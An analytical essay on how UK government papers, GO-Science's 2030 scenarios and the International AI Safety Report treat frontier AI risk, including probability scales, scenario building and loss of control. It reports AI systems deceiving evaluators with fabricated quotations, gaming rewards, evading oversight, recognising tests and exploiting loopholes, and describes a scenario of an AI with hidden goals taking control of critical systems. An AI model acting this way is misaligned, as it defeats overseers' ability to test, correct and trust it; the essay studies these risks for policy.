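# Scenario methods in government assessments of frontier AI risk

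## Why official assessments avoid a single number, and how the UK discussion paper of 2023 did it

A scenario is a structured account of one plausible future. Planners use scenarios to test their plans, not to predict what will happen. Official bodies that assess the risks of advanced AI rely on scenarios and a few related techniques, and they rarely give a single probability for an outcome such as human extinction. An early example is the discussion paper that the British government published in October 2023 for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

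The UK government's *Frontier AI* defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. In 2023 these were mainly large language models such as the ones behind ChatGPT. The definition covers new models as the technology advances, so anyone who assesses frontier AI must also judge systems that don't exist yet.

Some individuals give a single probability. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter "AISN #81" (September 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, personally puts the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he judges current models low-risk. A figure like that is easy to remember and to compare with other dangers, but it is one person's judgement, and there are no past cases to check it against.

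Insurers can price house fires because houses burn down every year, but there is no such record for the loss of human control over AI. Specialists disagree about the probabilities and even about which outcomes to consider. Planners call this deep uncertainty. Averaging estimates under these conditions can mislead badly. If one expert says 1% and another says 49%, the mean is 25%, which neither of them believes.

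Officials have three substitutes for the single number:

- **Calibrated language** ties words to published ranges of probability. In the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, a companion to the discussion paper, analysts judged generative AI "unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025". On their scale "unlikely" means about 25 to 35%. The climate panel IPCC has a scale of its own.
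- **Reported disagreement** sets expert views side by side without averaging them. In the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, officials reported expert dates for human-level AI that ran from 2025 to 2070 to never.
- **Scenarios** leave likelihood out. Annex A also has five sketches of the world in 2030, and in one of them AI simply disappoints its investors.

An analyst who calls an outcome "unlikely" has taken a position that later events can count against. An official who reports that experts disagree only has to describe their views correctly, and someone who writes a scenario only has to keep it plausible.

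### The intelligence profession's scale

Defence Intelligence, part of the Ministry of Defence, developed a common yardstick for words of likelihood in the early 2000s, according to a UK government news story. Analysts across the British intelligence community now use an updated form, the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) Probability Yardstick. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) justifies using words on the grounds that most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, so a figure such as 55% would look more precise than it is. Each term has a published range so that writer and reader give it the same meaning. Here are the seven bands, with judgements from Annex B that use them.

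| Term | Range | Judgement in Annex B (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% | none |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Open-source models overtake the leading commercial ones by 2025 |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Generative AI fully automates computer hacking by 2025 |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Generative AI speeds up fields such as quantum computing and new materials by 2025 |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Physical security risks rise as generative AI enters more physical systems |
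| Highly likely | 80–90% | Criminals adopt generative AI as fast as the general population |
| Almost certain | 95–100% | Developers release larger, better language models |

The probability bands have gaps between them, such as the one from 20 to 25%, so an analyst has to choose the band above or below. Under the 2025 guidance, analysts also rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on the quality of the information, the rigour of the analysis and how volatile the subject is. Two judgements can both be "unlikely" even if one is based on solid reporting and the other on very little.

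The 2023 papers differ in how strictly they follow this scale. Annex B, which draws partly on intelligence assessments, follows it most closely, using the yardstick's terms throughout and printing the scale at the end. But it gives no confidence ratings, and some of its larger claims fall outside the scale. One is that synthetic media "could comprise a large proportion of online content" by 2026, which no outcome could have proved wrong.

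Annex A ends with the same yardstick but does not specify which judgements it applies to. This matters most for the gravest judgement, on existential risk. In the summary, the UK government wrote that many experts consider an existential threat from AI "highly unlikely". On the yardstick, that phrase means 10 to 20%, which would put the sceptics close to Hubinger and can hardly be what they meant. The body of the annex describes the same opinion as "very low likelihood", which is not a yardstick term, although the scale has a lower band that would have fitted better.

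The main discussion paper does not include the scale. It borrows "almost certainly" from Annex B for one claim about misuse, with a footnote, but uses everyday words for loss of control. One of its phrases, "a real possibility", is easily confused with "realistic possibility", which means 40 to 50% to an intelligence analyst. Only Annex B uses the scale strictly, and it looks no further than about 2025 and does not cover loss of control.

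### The discussion paper

The UK government published the paper on 25 October 2023, a week before the summit, without naming individual authors and with a notice that it did not represent government policy. Eight outside experts reviewed it, including Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner; Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist; Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher; and John McDermid, a safety engineer at the University of York. A second notice states that the reviewers only offered comments and that the text does not represent their views. Officials could therefore raise possibilities that the government had not endorsed, but the paper does not show what the government itself believed.

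The authors grouped the risks as societal harms, misuse and loss of control, and they described two routes to the last of these.

One way people could lose control of AI is by handing it over. Organisations let AI systems make more decisions because the systems are cheaper than human judgement or work at least as well, and users tend to trust automated advice too much. As production comes to depend on these systems, taking control back grows more expensive. AI could end up steering society against its long-term interests even if no developer intended it. Many people might notice this happening and still find it hard to stop, a problem the discussion paper compares to climate change.

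On the other route, AI systems increase their own influence. They would need a disposition to reduce human control, which could come from a malicious user's instructions or from goals that developers never intended. They would also need the capability to succeed against countermeasures. The UK government listed early signs of relevant skills in manipulation, cyber offence and autonomous replication, but judged that in 2023 these were not sufficient to pose significant risks. To cause a catastrophe, the AI systems would also have to gain some control over something important, such as military or financial systems. The two routes can combine, since a system that already holds authority would need to gain less by itself.

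A forecaster could put a probability on each of these three conditions (disposition, capability, access) and multiply them. Officials might hesitate to do this because the result varies so much with the estimates. Giving each condition a 20% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, produces 0.8% for the whole chain, while giving each 80% produces 51%. The 2023 discussion paper names the conditions without assigning probabilities to them.

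Instead of giving a single number, the UK discussion paper reports that experts disagree. It says many think the likelihood is "very low", while many are concerned that losing control of AI is "a real possibility" and could be permanent and catastrophic. The footnotes give rather thin support for this balance. For the sceptics, the paper cites one article, by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, whose main complaint is that talk of the end of humanity distracts from present harms. For the worried side, it cites public warnings by Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The chief executives of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic signed that statement, as did more than 100 professors of AI, but a person could sign it whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%. The two views also don't necessarily conflict, since someone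 who puts the chance of losing control at 2% could accept both descriptions. The paper doesn't show how many experts hold each view or how far apart their estimates are.

The 2023 discussion paper reports other people's probabilities for when human-level AI will arrive, along with their weaknesses, but reports none for loss of control. It cites surveys of machine-learning researchers in which the median respondent saw a greater than 10% chance of human-level AI by 2035, and adds that some forecasts based on computing costs and research inputs reach the same figure. It also notes that the three surveys had 406, 296 and 734 respondents and response rates of 17 to 20%, and that critics had attacked the most recent one. The next paragraph warns that many other researchers, perhaps most, do not expect AI to match human performance generally within twenty years. This is compatible with the survey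 result, because a person can give human-level AI a 10% chance by 2035 and still expect it after 2043.

The conclusion reads, "Regardless of likelihood, these risks require further research". This is nearly right for research. Suppose a research programme costs *C* and would reduce a loss of size *L* by a fraction *r* if the danger is real. The programme is worth funding whenever the probability of the danger exceeds *C*/(*rL*). Research is very cheap relative to the possible loss, so this threshold is tiny, and people who disagree widely about the probability can still agree to fund it. Governments at the summit did agree on one such effort, a state-of-the-science report that became the International AI Safety Report. The argument is weaker for more expensive measures. If a licensing regime or a halt to training costs a thousand times as much and works no better, the probability needed to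 justify it is a thousand times higher, so likelihood matters a great deal.

### Forecasts and existential risk in Annex A

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers and runs the government's foresight work, wrote Annex A after consulting more than 50 experts between April and September 2023. Annex A is more explicit than the main paper about the reasons for distrusting forecasts.

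GO-Science called quantitative forecasting "a limited tool". Forecasters must make assumptions about the future and may leave out relevant factors. The pool of expertise is often narrow, and technology forecasts are frequently too high or too low. For AI, it said, a number may miss factors such as the effect of combining several AI systems, public acceptance, organisational culture, legislation and regulation. Expert surveys go back to the early 1970s, but their results are hard to compare because they use different questions and definitions. Many also suffer from small samples, poor design or selection bias.

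For a government, the strongest objection to a single number is the one about regulation. A minister who asks for the probability of catastrophe in order to decide whether to regulate will get a figure that already assumes something about regulation. A forecaster can solve this only by giving two figures, one with regulation and one without. The other objections are weaker. Narrow expertise and biased samples affect any judgement that officials collect from experts, including the conversations behind Annex A, and GO-Science admitted in a note that its own sample was not statistically representative. GO-Science also wrote that forecasting is stronger in combination with qualitative insight, which is an argument for using both.

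Estimates vary widely for when artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine capability that reaches human level or better across most cognitive tasks, might arrive. Surveys from 2011 to 2022 estimated a 50% chance of human-level AI by dates ranging from 2040 to 2068. The experts GO-Science consulted gave dates for a first AGI ranging from 2025 to 2070, or answered "never". Several people at the leading laboratories thought some form of AGI was possible within five to ten years, while others did not consider it possible at all. A set of answers that includes "never" has no arithmetic mean, so the range is a more accurate summary here, though it is of little help to an official who must decide what to have ready by 2030.

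Annex A defines existential risk as human extinction or societal collapse. It states that there is "insufficient evidence to rule out" that highly capable future frontier AI could pose such a threat if misaligned or inadequately controlled. GO-Science added that many experts consider the likelihood very low and the plausible routes few. The annex then describes three proposed pathways. A self-improving system might pursue its goal in ways that harm people and avoid correction. Many key systems might come to rely on one company's model and then fail together. People might come to depend irreversibly on systems they do not understand.

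Taken literally, the central sentence is a very weak claim. It is true whether the probability is one in a million or one in two, and the word "could" weakens it further, because the evidence need only fail to exclude a possibility. It includes no date and no account of what evidence would settle the matter. A few paragraphs later, GO-Science conceded that there were no agreed metrics for the most dangerous characteristics, such as self-improvement or the ability to evade shutdown. The annex is also marked "Not a statement of government policy", so the claim does not bind ministers.

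The sentence is still useful because it puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to dismiss the risk, and in 2023 nobody had the evidence to meet it. GO-Science could also report some agreement on which capabilities would be most worrying, which gives officials something to monitor while the probability is still disputed. But the sentence doesn't help them judge whether extinction from AI deserves more or less attention than a pandemic.

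### Risks that do get a score

Elsewhere in the British government, officials routinely rate the likelihood of rare disasters. The National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country. The introduction to the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) explains that the government assesses both likelihood and potential impact. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2023* (2023) rated impact from 1 to 5. Cyber attacks on infrastructure scored 3, as ITPro reported in *Threat of cyber attacks to national security*, and the "catastrophic" class, for events with more than 1,000 deaths and tens of billions of pounds in damage, included pandemics and nuclear accidents. The 2023 edition also has an entry for nuclear miscalculation between other countries, so a shortage of past cases does not by itself keep a danger out of the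 register.

The register covers acute risks, meaning events that call for an emergency response. AI was instead included in the UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published by the Cabinet Office and GO-Science in July 2025. It covers 26 long-term challenges that wear down the economy, society or national security. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* argues that the "systemic and enduring nature" of such risks makes traditional probabilistic assessment less effective. Its method combined gathering evidence, running futures workshops where no government scenarios already existed, and mapping how the risks affect one another.

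The entry on AI concentrates on frontier models and gives no score for likelihood or impact. It sets out current evidence, examples of vulnerabilities and mitigations, and a short list of possible developments, including AI-enabled disinformation, job losses and an arms race between states. A diagram links AI to acute risks such as cyber attacks and biological weapons. The entry does not mention loss of control, and it cites Annex A only for what AI systems can do.

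The official reason for leaving out probabilities fits some of these harms better than others. Bias and job displacement build up over years, and so would the gradual handover of decisions that the 2023 discussion paper describes. A system seizing control of critical infrastructure would be an emergency with a clear start, much like the events in the register. Long-running AI risks can also be given numbers. For MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap*, researchers asked experts to divide 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each of 24 AI risks over 2025 to 2030, assuming business as usual. This let each expert express a spread of outcomes, but the published map shows only the average across experts, which hides the kind of disagreement that the British papers report.

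In February 2026 the Cabinet Office received a parliamentary question on whether the next register would include scenarios for loss of control. The minister Dan Jarvis replied that the government keeps all risks under review and that the 2025 register already refers to AI as a chronic risk, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The next edition, published that July, added seven risks, including interference in the democratic process and cyber attacks on water infrastructure and police systems, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. Defence Online (2026) described AI as making cyber attacks more sophisticated and more common, so AI can raise the likelihood of risks that the register does score.

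## The Government Office for Science scenarios to 2030

The five sketches of 2030 in Annex A came from a longer GO-Science project. The full account, GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), is dated January 2024, but the government published it only in April 2025. More than 70 experts from industry, universities and government contributed. They worked quickly because the results had to inform the Bletchley summit. GO-Science published a revised set in June 2026.

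### How GO-Science built the scenarios

The four-step method combines expert workshops with morphological analysis, which lists every combination of outcomes and removes those whose parts do not fit together.

1. The team listed 27 sub-uncertainties, such as self-improvement and compute constraints, and grouped them into five critical uncertainties. These are factors that matter greatly to the future of AI and whose course is highly uncertain: capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; level and distribution of use; and the geopolitical context.
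2. For each one they described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. On access, for example, either a few big companies control the models or many start-ups and open-source developers run their own. Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations.
3. They compared each outcome with every other and dropped the combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted to help choose the final five.
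4. They wrote a narrative for each of the five and brought back the detail that the two-way split had removed, with scores from 1 to 5.

Step 3 eliminates combinations by checking pairs of outcomes. If the experts had decided that people would never make heavy use of unsafe AI, that judgement would have removed 8 of the 32 combinations, because the other three uncertainties could each still have either outcome. Checking pairs saves a lot of work on larger grids. Ten uncertainties would give 1,024 combinations but only 180 pairs.

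Although no scenario has a probability, likelihood still affected the selection, because experts who call a combination "particularly implausible" think it very improbable. The vote then selected for variety and interest, so the fact that three of the five scenarios share a feature does not show how likely that feature is.

### The 2023 set

A higher access score means that frontier models are more open.

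| Scenario | The world in 2030 | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Open-source developers release powerful autonomous agents; accidents and attacks follow | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Big firms automate jobs with narrow systems; the public turns against AI | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | Many actors run moderately capable systems; malicious tools spread | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
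| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Society depends on very general systems, one of them perhaps impossible to evaluate fully | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| AI Disappoints | Progress is slow and investors move to fusion and quantum computing | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Global cooperation never scores above 3, and it reaches 3 only in the world where AI disappoints. Two design decisions help to explain this. GO-Science wrote the scenarios "policy-off", with no new UK government action, so that officials could test new policies against them. It also left out any largely favourable future, because most of the experts it consulted thought a good outcome would need government intervention. At the top of the cooperation scale, countries share resources and align their regulations. Such a world would already include much of the policy being tested, and would probably be favourable. However, the policy-off rule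 covers only the UK, and other countries could align their regulations without the UK.

Any forecast of harm assumes something about regulation, and the policy-off rule makes that assumption explicit. But the rule also affects the findings. GO-Science concluded that stronger international collaboration is a "low regret" aim because problems are harder to manage when countries act separately. None of the scenarios combines strong cooperation with persistent problems, so the set could hardly have supported the opposite conclusion. An official who wants to plan for strong cooperation has to add it as a shock, an unexpected event imposed on a scenario. GO-Science suggests universal support for safety standards as one such shock.

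GO-Science also discussed the scenarios with 32 members of the public in three locations. They put safety above capability and preferred the "AI Disappoints" scenario. However, the sample was small, and facilitators had warned them that the scenarios focused on risks.

### A worked stress test

Stress-testing means checking how a policy would perform in each scenario. GO-Science provides a grid with a column for each scenario and asks what would help or hinder the policy, whether it would count as a success in 2030, who would gain or lose, and what officials should change now. The answers are in words, but the following illustration uses invented policies and scores to show what happens when the answers conflict.

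Policy A licenses a few developers. It scores 10 if access to frontier models is controlled, but only 2 if access is open, because most developers are then outside the licensing regime. Policy B combines licensing with resilience measures, such as stronger defences against cyber attacks, and scores 7 either way. Regret is the gap between a policy's score and the best score available in the same world.

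| Policy | Score, controlled access | Score, open access | Regret, controlled access | Regret, open access | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: licensing | 10 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| B: licensing plus resilience | 7 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

An official who wants to limit the worst regret picks B. But if *p* is the probability of open access, A's expected score is 10(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 10 − 8*p*, which is higher than B's 7 whenever *p* is below 0.375. If *p* is 1%, A's expected score is 9.92, and an official who chose B would give up almost three points to guard against a remote possibility.

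The main objection to unweighted scenarios is that they leave readers to supply the probabilities, which readers may do without noticing. They could, for example, simply count the scenarios. In the 2023 set, two of the five have open access, which suggests a probability of 0.4 and gives B a narrow win, 7 to 6.8. If the experts had voted for a controlled-access scenario in place of the Wild West, the same count would give 0.2 and A would win by 8.4 to 7. The choice of policy would then depend on which scenarios the experts voted most interesting.

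The revised edition, GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), gives its reasons for not using probabilities. It describes scenarios as a tool for deep uncertainty, which it argues neither more data nor calculation can resolve. It advises planners instead to look for actions that would work in many futures and to watch for signs of which future is arriving.

This answer works for the low-cost measures on the 2023 list of low-regret actions, such as teaching people to use AI safely, because they can be justified without a probability. It is weaker for open access, which GO-Science listed separately as a trade-off. A minister choosing between A and B needs to judge only whether the probability of open access is above or below 37.5%, not its exact value, and data can help with that. For example, GO-Science cites an estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the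 best closed models by about three months. Climate researchers have had a similar dispute over whether to attach probabilities to emissions scenarios.

### The 2026 revision

GO-Science prepared the new edition with the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. GO-Science made labour displacement a sixth critical uncertainty so that users would not confuse how widely people use AI with what it does to jobs. It also renamed safety "security" and grouped the scenarios into three trajectories, in which progress in AI capabilities has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030.

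| Scenario | Trajectory | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slowed | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | Slowed | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | Continued | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | Continued | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | Taken off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

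In Slow Burn, a market correction in 2028 and limits on computing power hold back AI, which changes less than people expected. In Open Frontier, progress also slows, but open-weight models nearly catch up with closed ones, and criminals and hostile states use them heavily. In both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI can do most of the work of a remote employee. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks and the economy booms. In Transformation Economy, two US companies dominate the market and British unemployment reaches recession levels.

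In Take-Off, the loss-of-control scenario, the leading AI system has acquired hidden goals during training and outperforms experts at almost everything, and its operators have given it control over critical systems because they are in an arms race. The 2023 discussion paper named this kind of disposition, capability and access as conditions for catastrophe. The outlook to 2040 adds that such a system could, in the most extreme case, pose an existential threat. Transformation Economy describes the slower route to loss of control, in which managers overrule their AI agents less and less often.

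The scores are rough, and GO-Science gives Slow Burn a 3 for access in the main text but a 2 in an annex. The scales have also moved, because 1 and 5 mark the limits of what seemed plausible for 2030 at the time of writing. Cooperation now reaches 5 in Augmented Growth, but a 5 requires only that countries agree on shared standards, even as their rivalry and military uses of AI continue.

The Augmented Growth scenario is also hard to reconcile with the policy-off rule, which GO-Science kept. The allies who set its safety standards include the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance to which the UK belongs. A department that wanted to use the scenario to test a British campaign for such standards would find the standards already in place.

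The new set also has no scenario like Unpredictable Advanced AI, in which AI is very capable but people make little use of it. GO-Science acknowledges that this could happen, for example if laws or public distrust hold adoption back.

GO-Science warned in its key findings that AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms, without government intervention". This wording is firmer than Annex A's but does not indicate how likely such harms are. The condition about government intervention fits the scenarios, which were written without any. It also gives ministers a reason to act, but no estimate of how much their action would reduce the risk. Like its predecessor, the document is not a statement of policy.

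### Likelihood by another route

GO-Science says that estimating the likelihood of each scenario is outside the scope of its work. But it writes that AI systems will "likely" operate more autonomously by 2030, and that human-level capabilities in high-risk fields such as cyber offence will "likely" arrive before robust methods for aligning AI with its operators' intentions. It also calls AI "unlikely to conclusively disappoint" when explaining why Slow Burn replaced AI Disappoints. It does not link any of these terms to the intelligence profession's yardstick.

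One of these judgements counts directly against the Open Frontier scenario, in which many companies and countries compete at the frontier. GO-Science expects the frontier market to remain highly concentrated, with the dominance of a few companies "likely to continue or increase further". Readers can infer that officials think this scenario less likely than not, at least on that point.

The judgement would help with the choice between policies A and B if "likely" had a fixed meaning. On the yardstick, it covers 55 to 75%. Using market concentration as a proxy for controlled access gives open access a probability of 25 to 45%, a range that includes the 37.5% threshold. GO-Science would have to be more precise to settle the choice, but it has already gone further than its disclaimer suggests.

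### How the scenarios have aged

AI Disappoints was the low-end scenario in the 2023 set. Its turning point was an "AI bust" in 2025, when investors pulled out and start-ups failed. In the scenario's 2030, only a minority of users had semi-autonomous agents working. GO-Science reported in the new edition that capital spending by the largest technology firms had in fact more than doubled between 2023 and 2025. It also cited measurements by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The length of software task that leading models could complete about half the time had risen from around 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

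GO-Science raised the low end in response. A capability score of 1 now means that AI in 2030 is substantially more capable than in 2026 but still "cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs" or learn continuously once in use. The first of these limits was outdated within about four months. In October 2026, an internal Claude model found the core of a new algorithm for 3-SAT with no human input. Anthropic published the result in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

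The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether a set of true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three of the variables. Under the exponential time hypothesis, which many other results in computer science relied on, the time needed to solve it must grow exponentially with the number of variables. The new algorithm is faster than that, so the hypothesis is false. The proof is written in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step.

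Refuting a central hypothesis is a breakthrough on any ordinary reading of the word. One could still defend the floor because mathematics is unusually easy to check, and GO-Science expected AI to beat experts in checkable fields even if progress slowed. But its examples for the slow trajectory were software engineering, cybersecurity and optimisation, and it added mathematics only in the middle trajectory. The rest of the floor concerns whether AI can learn on the job, negotiate, or carry out open-ended work reliably, and a theorem is little evidence about those abilities.

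The error came from the experts' judgement of what was plausible. Morphological analysis can only combine the outcomes that people give it, and a forecaster who relied on the same experts might have made the same mistake by setting a probability too low. The result means that Slow Burn and Open Frontier, which assume the same minimum level of capability, describe AI in 2030 as unable to do something it did in 2026. It does not make Take-Off likely or rule out a slowdown after 2028 from a higher starting point. Officials can still use the Slow Burn and Open Frontier material on slow adoption or open-weight models, but they need to raise the level of capability first.

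Both editions set the low end too low. Two editions are limited evidence, but departments should be wary of using Slow Burn as their cautious, business-as-usual case.

### Use in departments

GO-Science reports that departments have used the 2023 scenarios widely and ask for them regularly. Twelve departments and the AI Security Institute took part in workshops for the new set. The new edition describes only one department's use of the scenarios in detail. The Department of Health and Social Care adapted them to test its strategies.

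Health officials treated high AI capability as a baseline and asked how well the UK could deploy, govern and profit from it. They kept the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios, extended each further into the future, and compared the effects on patients, staff, the health and care systems, and equity. They then asked clinicians, regulators, academics and people in the AI sector in interviews whether the results were credible, and revised the scenarios in response. The published account does not name any policy that changed as a result, so it is evidence that a department found the scenarios usable, but not yet evidence that they improved a decision.

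The health department left out both slow scenarios, which in effect gave them no weight. Critics say users of unweighted scenarios must supply their own probabilities, and the department did so, though it presented the omission as a choice about which questions mattered for health.

Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) reports that Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, wants the scenarios to serve as a "shared baseline" across government. Using the same scenarios makes it easier for the Treasury, for example, to compare plans from the health and education departments. But any mistake in the scenarios then affects every plan that relies on them. The health department happened to avoid the error in the capability floor because it had dropped the two scenarios that contain it.

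## How the International AI Safety Report handles expert disagreement

The countries at the Bletchley Park summit agreed in November 2023 to support a shared scientific report on the risks of advanced AI. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, each in time for another international AI summit. The report covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. According to *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), published by the Montreal research institute Mila, the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) inspired the project.

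### Who decides the text

Yoshua Bengio, who also reviewed the 2023 discussion paper, has chaired all three versions of the report. For the 2026 edition he led more than 30 writers. Outside specialists commented on early drafts, and a combined draft then went to senior advisers, companies, civil society groups and an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international organisations. The panel gives only technical feedback. The writers decide which comments to adopt, and Bengio is ultimately responsible for the text.

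Governments cannot veto the report's wording and have not committed themselves to it. According to its disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of Bengio, the contributors or the governments that supported it. The report makes no policy recommendations and leaves policymakers to decide how much caution an ambiguous risk deserves.

Thirty governments nominated panel members for the first two versions of the report. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists 29. The United States is missing, and Bengio confirmed that it declined to back the new edition. Since the panel only advises, this does little to weaken the report's evidence. It matters more for the report's influence, because US developers produced nearly two-thirds of the notable AI models of 2024.

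The interim version, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), has a page of "Differing views", where panel members who still disagreed with a near-final draft could have their objections printed. One of the 32 members, Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, did so. He found the general tone "excessively negative" and worried that readers would think the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that the report would then have less effect on policymakers. He also asked for more on the social effects of generative AI and called the absence of human rights assessments a significant omission.

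That page records who objected, to what and why, but not whether the other 31 members agreed with every line or chose not to object in print. Neither full edition has such a page. Both describe disagreement in the body of the text instead, and mostly attribute each view to "some experts".

### Loss of control in the 2025 edition

Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) sets out three positions on whether people will lose control of AI within several years. Some experts consider it implausible, some consider it likely, and some see a modest likelihood that deserves attention because the harm could be severe. Experts broadly agreed that AI at the time could not cause such a loss of control, but they disagreed about whether future systems would gain the necessary capabilities and whether those systems would use them to undermine human control.

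The main new evidence on capabilities came from tests of OpenAI's o1 model, which showed rudimentary forms of several worrying skills, such as evading oversight. But better oversight would raise the level of skill an AI system needs to escape it. The International AI Safety Report could not rule out sufficient capabilities within several years if progress was extremely rapid, but otherwise considered this "unlikely".

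That conditional judgement may explain much of the disagreement. Take two imaginary experts who agree that dangerous capabilities have a 50% chance of arriving if progress is extremely rapid and a 2% chance if it is not. One gives extremely rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 60%. Their overall figures are 6.8% and 30.8%, although they disagree only about the speed of progress. (The chance of actually losing control would be lower, since the systems would also have to use the capabilities.)

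Whether AI systems would do so is harder to judge. The 2025 edition includes these arguments for concern:

- In one experiment, people with too little time rated summaries written by an AI system. The system learned to write summaries that were more convincing but less accurate, some with fake quotations.
- In another, researchers rewarded a system for picking up a coin in a video game. It learned to go to the coin's usual location, and it ignored the coin when they moved it.
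- Some mathematical models suggest that most goals are easier to achieve without an overseer who can interfere. A capable system that had acquired the wrong goals would then tend to undermine control.

There are replies to each of these arguments. Training on human feedback has greatly reduced some kinds of unwanted behaviour, and AI can help people give better feedback. Errors like the one with the coin tend to decline as systems train on more examples, and there was little evidence that they were a major problem in general-purpose AI. Some of the mathematical models falsely assume that a system is equally likely to generalise from its training in every possible way.

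The International AI Safety Report does weigh individual studies here, but it does not connect them to the three positions. A reader therefore cannot tell whether the experts who find loss of control implausible reject the experiments or just doubt that the results apply to future systems. The report also does not give the number of experts who hold each position.

### Jobs

The dispute about jobs takes the same form but draws on more data. The 2025 edition reports that some economists think widespread automation and falling wages are possible within ten years, while others do not expect a sudden change soon. Many expect new jobs and higher demand elsewhere to offset the losses, at least in part. Apart from the word "many", the edition does not indicate how many economists hold each view.

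Economists worried about jobs can cite an estimate that AI could affect 60% of jobs in advanced economies, and a study of one online labour market where postings for writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. Their opponents can reply that automation has historically raised average wages in the long run without lasting damage to employment. Cost also slows adoption, and one study found that businesses could profitably automate only 23% of the visual tasks that computers could do. Other findings fit both views. For example, customer service agents became 14% more productive with AI, and an employer could use that gain to serve more customers or to employ fewer agents.

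The International AI Safety Report attributes economists' disagreement to different expectations about how fast AI will improve, how much labour it could replace and how quickly the economy will adopt it. Explaining the disagreement is more useful than only reporting it, because a finance ministry can monitor all three factors.

By the 2026 edition, studies in Denmark and the United States had found no effect on overall employment. Several others had found falling employment among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. These results narrow the dispute about AI's effect on employment so far, but they cannot settle what more capable systems will do, and no comparable statistics exist for loss of control.

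### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report says policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, on limited evidence, their measures may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but if they wait for stronger evidence, it may arrive too late for them to prepare. The 2025 edition gives the example of cheating with AI in education, which went from negligible to widespread within a year.

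The choice between acting and waiting depends partly on how likely a timely warning is. In an invented example, a safeguard costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 100 if it is in place before the danger arrives. A government can pay for it now, or wait and pay only if a warning comes.

| Chance that the danger is real | Chance of a timely warning if it is | Expected cost of acting now | Expected cost of waiting |
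|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 1 | 0.55 |
| 5% | 50% | 1 | 2.53 |
| 1% | 50% | 1 | 0.51 |

If the chance of danger is 5%, waiting is better only if warnings are reliable. If it is 1%, waiting is better even if half of the warnings fail. A government therefore needs at least a rough estimate of both the chance of danger and the chance that a warning fails, but the International AI Safety Report gives neither figure for loss of control.

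Bengio and colleagues found that models had become more likely to recognise when they were being tested and to exploit loopholes in the tests. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected until a model was already in use, which weakens the case for waiting to act. They also strengthened their warning about acting too early, and now describe premature measures as potentially harmful as well as ineffective.

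Some companies and governments try to reduce the dilemma by deciding in advance which evidence will trigger which safeguards. This keeps costs low until the evidence appears, but it relies on tests that a model may distinguish from real use. Others require developers to show that a model is safe before they release it, so a lack of evidence delays the release.

### Loss of control in the 2026 edition

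The writers changed their account of loss of control in several ways.

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | AI operates outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it | AI operates outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible |
| Period | The next several years | None |
| Expert positions | Implausible; likely; modest likelihood but severe | Implausible; likely enough to merit attention because of the severity |
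| Conditions | Capabilities; their use against control | Capabilities; a propensity to use them; a deployment environment that allows it |
| Experts holding each position | No figures | No figures |

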